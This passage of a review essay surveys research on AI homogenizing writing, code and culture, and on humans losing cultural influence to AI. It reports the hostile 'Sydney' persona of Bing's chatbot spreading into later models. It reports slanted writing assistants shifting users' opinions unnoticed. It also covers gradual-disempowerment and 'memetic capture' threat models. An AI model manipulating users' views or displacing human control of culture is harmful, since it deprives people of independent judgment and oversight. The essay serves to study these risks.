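Indians also relied more on the suggestions, which could account for part of their larger shift. About 53% of the text in their essays came from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues regard the heavier reliance as part of the finding, since non-native speakers may find suggestions in English more useful. That is reasonable for studying what happens when people in both countries get the same tool, but it leaves open how much of the shift comes from the Western slant of the suggestions.

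### The length objection

Liu and Shu show that text length can affect similarity scores enough to mislead researchers who compare texts over time. When they compared the same 20,000 Reddit comments using one embedding model, DeBERTa, the average similarity was 0.904 for the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 for the first 150.

Liu had earlier used this model on two political forums and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. To test that result, Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, from any forum, month or author. The replacements matched the originals only in length, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. In the model's results, the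 shrinking appeared as growing diversity, so when it stopped, the comments appeared to shift toward uniformity.

Answers grew longer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, similarity rose by about 1.6 SD on two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux. It rose by 1.9 and 2.1 SD in the shuffled answers, so length accounted for all of the apparent convergence. After properly accounting for length, Liu and Shu found no homogenization following ChatGPT's release on the technical sites or within either political group.

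The objection has little force against Agarwal and colleagues, who compared randomly assigned groups writing essays of similar length. It also does not apply directly to Sourati and colleagues, because their measure of style does not use embeddings, but several of the features they measure do depend on length. For example, a writer might use 70 different words in a 100-word text, a type-token ratio of 0.70. Over 1,000 words, the same writer would repeat common words and might use only 400 different ones, a ratio of 0.40. A forum with posts of both lengths would show high variance in this ratio even if one person had written every post, and the variance would fall if the posts became similar in length.

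Sourati and colleagues excluded Reddit texts under 200 words, but their definition of the measure includes no other adjustment for length. Some of the decline since 2022 could therefore reflect texts becoming more uniform in length. The rewriting experiment could have the same problem if models shortened long texts and lengthened short ones. Recalculating the features on an equal number of words from each text would largely settle whether length contributed to these results.

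In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) used measures designed to be stable across text lengths to analyse 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, which they count as evidence against homogenization. Greater variety within each paper is weak evidence, however, because papers can each use a wider range of words and still resemble one another. Their more relevant finding concerns phrases that different papers share. This overlap began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have started the convergence in this field. By 2026 the overlap was back at its historical level.

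Doshi and Li (2025) likewise report that styles became more varied in a long-run collection of creative writing, while themes converged on AI-related topics. Given these results, a general decline in stylistic variety is less certain than the effect of polishing on a given set of texts.

### Same syntax, different solutions

Style and meaning are hard to separate in prose but easier in computer code, where two programs can use the same names and layout but solve a problem in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people published from 2019 to mid-2026 for contests on Kaggle, a site where they compete to build the best predictive model.

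Programs that use random numbers often set a "seed", an arbitrary starting value that makes the results repeatable. Many programmers choose 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

Burtch removed seeds and comments from the programs, then compared those within each contest by syntax, using a weighted count of short code fragments, and by approach, using an embedding model trained to search code. In a check on artificial programs, the first measure grouped those with the same variable names, and the second grouped those with the same method. After ChatGPT's release, the distance between programs in syntax fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, from about 0.78. The estimated fall for approach was 0.0007 a month, which was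 not statistically significant.

That difference is less conclusive than it looks, because the margin of error for approach includes a fall as large as the one for syntax. Burtch also centred and rescaled the embeddings for this comparison, the procedure that reversed the short-story result. The difference is clearer on a second measure, which counts the independent directions in which a contest's programs differ and avoids the rescaling. On that measure, variety fell in syntax but not in approach. Still, in contests where more programs seemed to have AI-written comments, approaches were somewhat more similar, by about half as much as syntax was. Liu and Shu add that none of the 12 studies of change over time in their survey, including this one, appears to have adjusted its similarity scores for length.

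*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a study with a sample of 372,793 from four American universities, proposes that AI can make vocabulary more varied while ideas converge. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' own output. A study that measures only wording could therefore understate the convergence of ideas, or overstate it where wording converges and ideas do not.

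Burtch attributes the Kaggle pattern to what people delegate. Convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine code for loading and plotting data, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm was unaffected. A contestant might tell the AI assistant which algorithm to use and leave the rest to its defaults. The metaphor writers in Dong and Yakura's study similarly kept their own ideas and got help with the explanations. Kaggle also gives contestants a reason to choose the method themselves, because it rewards them for finding a better approach than their rivals. Burtch expects approaches to converge as well where people have less reason to make that choice.

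## From lost variety to lost human influence

If AI makes people's work more alike, the harm could go beyond duller reading. Researchers at the University of Southern California fear that it will reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. This fear usually rests on the theory of cultural evolution, which holds that ideas, skills and customs change over time roughly as species do.

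Cultural evolution needs variation (different ideas and practices in a population), transmission (people passing them on) and selection (some becoming more common than others). *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates each with a change in Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added a new way of fighting, the printing press changed how ideas spread, and the Renaissance revived a preference for classical art.

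AI now plays a part in all three processes. Image generators add variation by combining concepts that people rarely put together, such as an armchair and an avocado. Chatbots transmit knowledge, and recommendation algorithms select which songs and posts reach a user. People, in turn, select which AI systems to use. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether variety will rise or fall overall. A few dominant models could make cultures more alike, but highly personalized ones could divide people until they no longer share a view of the world.

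### A model of slower progress

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how a loss of variety could slow cumulative cultural evolution, the build-up of skills and knowledge over generations. It starts from a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a lucky or inventive few surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them.

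Each learner's skill comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak, μ, lies alpha (α) below the skill of the person copied, and beta (β) sets the spread of the results. The mean lies 0.577β above the peak, so the average learner ends up at −α + 0.577β relative to the person copied.

The best learner does much better. The chance that one learner scores below x is exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). The chance that all N learners do so is this expression to the power N, which gives the same formula with μ + β ln N in place of μ. The best result therefore follows the same curve, shifted up by β ln N. Relative to the person copied, its expected value is:

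−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI lowers both α and β. In their main comparison, AI that assists people, who still do most of the work, lowers α by 20% and β by 5%. AI that replaces most of a person's work halves both. The effect is easiest to see with illustrative values of α = 3, β = 1 and N = 100:

| | α | β | Average learner | Best of 100 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
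| No AI | 3 | 1 | −2.42 | +2.18 |
| Assisting AI | 2.4 | 0.95 | −1.85 | +2.52 |
| Replacing AI | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.21 | +1.09 |

The average person does best with the replacing AI, but the group then advances only half as fast as it would without AI, because nobody gets far ahead of the person they copied. This conflict resembles the social dilemma Doshi and Hauser described for short stories.

In the simulations, people also compared themselves with others and tended to adopt the AI habits of anyone more skilled. When everyone could learn from everyone, replacing AI was the only kind that remained in use. But Zhong and colleagues also followed separate populations. After 18 generations, the population that started with some users of assisting AI overtook the one that started with users of replacing AI.

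Dividing people into groups could change which habit spread. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups. One group had no AI, one began with 10% of members using assisting AI, and one began with 10% using replacing AI. When 85% of encounters stayed within a group, the assisting group pulled ahead and the others gradually copied it. In 100 further runs with different values, assisting AI took over only when more than about 90% of encounters stayed within a group. Cultures that share the internet and a few chatbots are unlikely to be that separate.

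The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In the table, assisting AI speeds up progress because the smaller error matters more than the slightly smaller spread. With more than about 91,000 learners, the order would reverse, because spread matters more in larger groups. For the runs that produced the 90% threshold, Zhong and colleagues assumed that assisting AI halves β, which would cut its gain in the table from 2.52 to 0.19.

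Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting cut the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%, which corresponds to a fall in β of 11% to 29%. Halving β would cut the variance by 75%. If AI that replaces people halved α but lowered β by only 29%, the gain would be 2.16, almost the same as without AI. This comparison is rough because variety in style differs from variety in skill, and because AI leaves more to the person when it rewrites a text than when it writes one from scratch. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative validation.

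### When AI makes the discoveries

The model also assumes that all new variation comes from human learners, so AI can change how well they copy one another but can't make advances of its own. Go is a counterexample. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research showing that professional players' decisions barely improved from 1950 until AlphaGo appeared, then suddenly got better. Players copied some of its moves and developed others that neither people nor AlphaGo had played.

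AI has also made discoveries outside Go. Liu Xia (2026) reports in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI driving culture and cognition toward homogeneity?") that AI combined with evolutionary search can find algorithms and game strategies that people had not imagined.

In the model, such contributions would act like extra learners. With replacing AI, the number of attempts per generation would have to rise from 100 to about 890 to restore the gain of 2.18. AI can easily make hundreds of extra attempts, but the formula assumes that they are independent. Wenger and Kenett found that even rival companies' models give similar answers, so many attempts by language models might count as only a few independent ones.

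Someone also has to recognize the best attempt. That is easy in Go, where one side wins, and often in programming, where people can test the code. A novel has no comparable test, so the model's pessimistic prediction is more convincing for fiction than for engineering. Zhong and colleagues likewise see more long-term risk in open-ended work than in problems with a defined goal. They add that AI might speed up learning so much that culture reaches a very high level before it stalls.

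### Culture without human hosts

Discoveries by AI could make up for lost human variety while leaving people with less influence over their culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system seizing power.

The argument about culture begins with the fact that ideas have always needed people to survive. A recipe or a religion lasts only if people remember it and pass it on. Ideas that helped a community therefore tended to spread, while those that severely damaged one tended to disappear with it. Many harmful ideas survived, but this dependence limited the harm they could do. People also steer culture deliberately, for example through schools and public criticism.

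Earlier technologies did not remove this dependence. The printing press changed how books spread, but people still had to write, choose and read them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over all of these roles, and that people will have reasons to let it. AI companions are more patient than most humans, AI-made songs and stories are cheap and easy to personalize, and people who avoid AI may find it harder to take part in a culture that depends on it.

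Once AI systems create, spread and select much of a culture, an idea can succeed because those systems can easily process and repeat it, whether or not it benefits people. Even if human tastes still determined what spread, AI could find addictive content or extreme ideologies faster than societies learned to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, which put the personality into the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt it after a few lines of prompting. But people still had influence. The personality spread because users found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

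Kulveit's later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, is mainly about what limits the harm an idea can do. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that the dead would rise and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out. Kulveit compares such beliefs to viruses. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly stops spreading, but one that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another and still thrive. Ideas that circulated mainly among AI systems could likewise persist however much they harmed people. Kulveit thinks such ideas are less likely to cause mass self-destruction than to persuade people to spend their resources spreading them through AI.

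Commenters on the essay replied that the Xhosa now number more than nine million, even though most of the world's ideas do not depend on them. They also asked why ideas that no longer needed people would be hostile rather than indifferent. These are good objections to a prediction of disaster, but Kulveit's main claim is only that a limit on harm would disappear. Harm would still need another cause, such as competition for money and attention. The limit also remains as long as AI systems depend on people to pay for and use them.

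In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people might not notice they are losing influence over their culture. In "memetic capture", AI gradually takes over how communities produce, select, transmit and contest ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they cannot tell. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but culture shapes what people want, so they may mistake outside influence for their own change of mind. This is plausible, but it makes memetic capture hard to disprove, because people would feel content in either a healthy culture or a captured one.

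### Why the two worries are separate

Sahoo proposes to track the problem with a Cultural Human Influence Index. Three of its four scores measure influence: how much of the culture people consume is human-made, how many decisions about what to promote are made by humans, and how much social time people spend with each other instead of with AI. The fourth compares the diversity of AI-made works with that of human-made ones. The index is a weighted average of all four, so it doesn't distinguish influence from variety.

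Suppose the four scores count equally. A country where AI makes and selects most of the culture, but with great variety, might score 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A country where people do more of the making and selecting, but AI's output is monotonous, might score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Both average 0.5. The diversity score could rise if AI made people's work more uniform, because human work is the baseline. Sahoo recognizes that the baseline could shrink and says it should then be recalibrated.

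Either loss can happen without the other. A streaming service could offer every listener a different AI-made genre, making music more varied while musicians and critics lost their say in it. A country's voters could choose to have all schools teach one standard dialect, which would reduce variety while leaving people in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which human culture flourishes more than ever but becomes marginal. They compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, which they see as in some ways more vibrant than ever but with relatively little influence within modern states.

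The literature on influence also makes little use of the homogenization experiments. *Machine culture* appeared the year before Doshi and Hauser's paper. Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Doshi and Hauser; they cite *Machine culture* for the claim that AI guides what people create. Sahoo describes a "homogenising pressure" from biased training data but cites none of the experiments as evidence.

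Zhong and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser for the claim that AI gives everyone similar results when it replaces their work. But Doshi and Hauser's participants received only ideas from AI and wrote the stories themselves, which is assistance in the model's terms. The experiment therefore supports the assumption that AI reduces variety when it assists people, but gives no direct evidence about AI that replaces their work. Zhong and colleagues also cite Sourati and colleagues' study of style as indirect support for the assumption that AI reduces variation.

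### Slanted suggestions

Better evidence on influence comes from experiments that measure whether AI changes what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

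*Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. The experiments covered other political questions, including standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

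Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. Liu Xia reports that surveys still showed an effect on opinions weeks later.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, based on interviews with 19 people and analysis of 1,291 AI co-writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then elaborated on those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. This supports part of Sahoo's claim that people can lose influence without noticing, and puts it in a form that researchers can test.

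However, humans chose the slant in these experiments, so the writers lost influence to whoever had set up the assistant. Outside the laboratory, that could be a company or a government. Kulveit and colleagues go further and worry about a culture that no group of humans steers. This kind of influence also doesn't always reduce variety. If half a population used an assistant that praised social media and the other half used one that condemned it, their opinions would move apart. The worries about lost variety and lost influence both apply when everyone uses the same slanted model, which could shift a whole population in one direction.

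AI can also influence people without anyone choosing a slant. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed unscripted speech from 824,634 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, words it uses especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common than they were estimated to have been without it. In a separate experiment with 496 people, participants adopted a chatbot's words after a short conversation with it, and the effect persisted after a distracting task. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the words probably spread without anyone planning it, although using such words more often is harmless.

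### Resistance and new cultures

According to Liu Xia's summary, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento and a co-author of *Machine culture*, says that globalization has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, while new small-scale cultures have kept emerging. Liu Xia adds that people want to be distinctive, and that more of them now deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

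This is a reasonable reply to the homogenization experiments, most of which end before people have time to react to the sameness. But a new subculture does not replace a lost language, and Liu Xia gives no figures for how common the avoidance is. People also can't avoid what they don't notice. A writer can easily drop "delve" once it becomes known as an AI word, but warnings did not protect participants in Naaman's experiments from slanted suggestions.

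Acerbi's point is also about variety, so it does not resolve the worry about influence. A fan community that formed around AI-made music would count as a new small-scale culture even if its members had no say in how the music developed.
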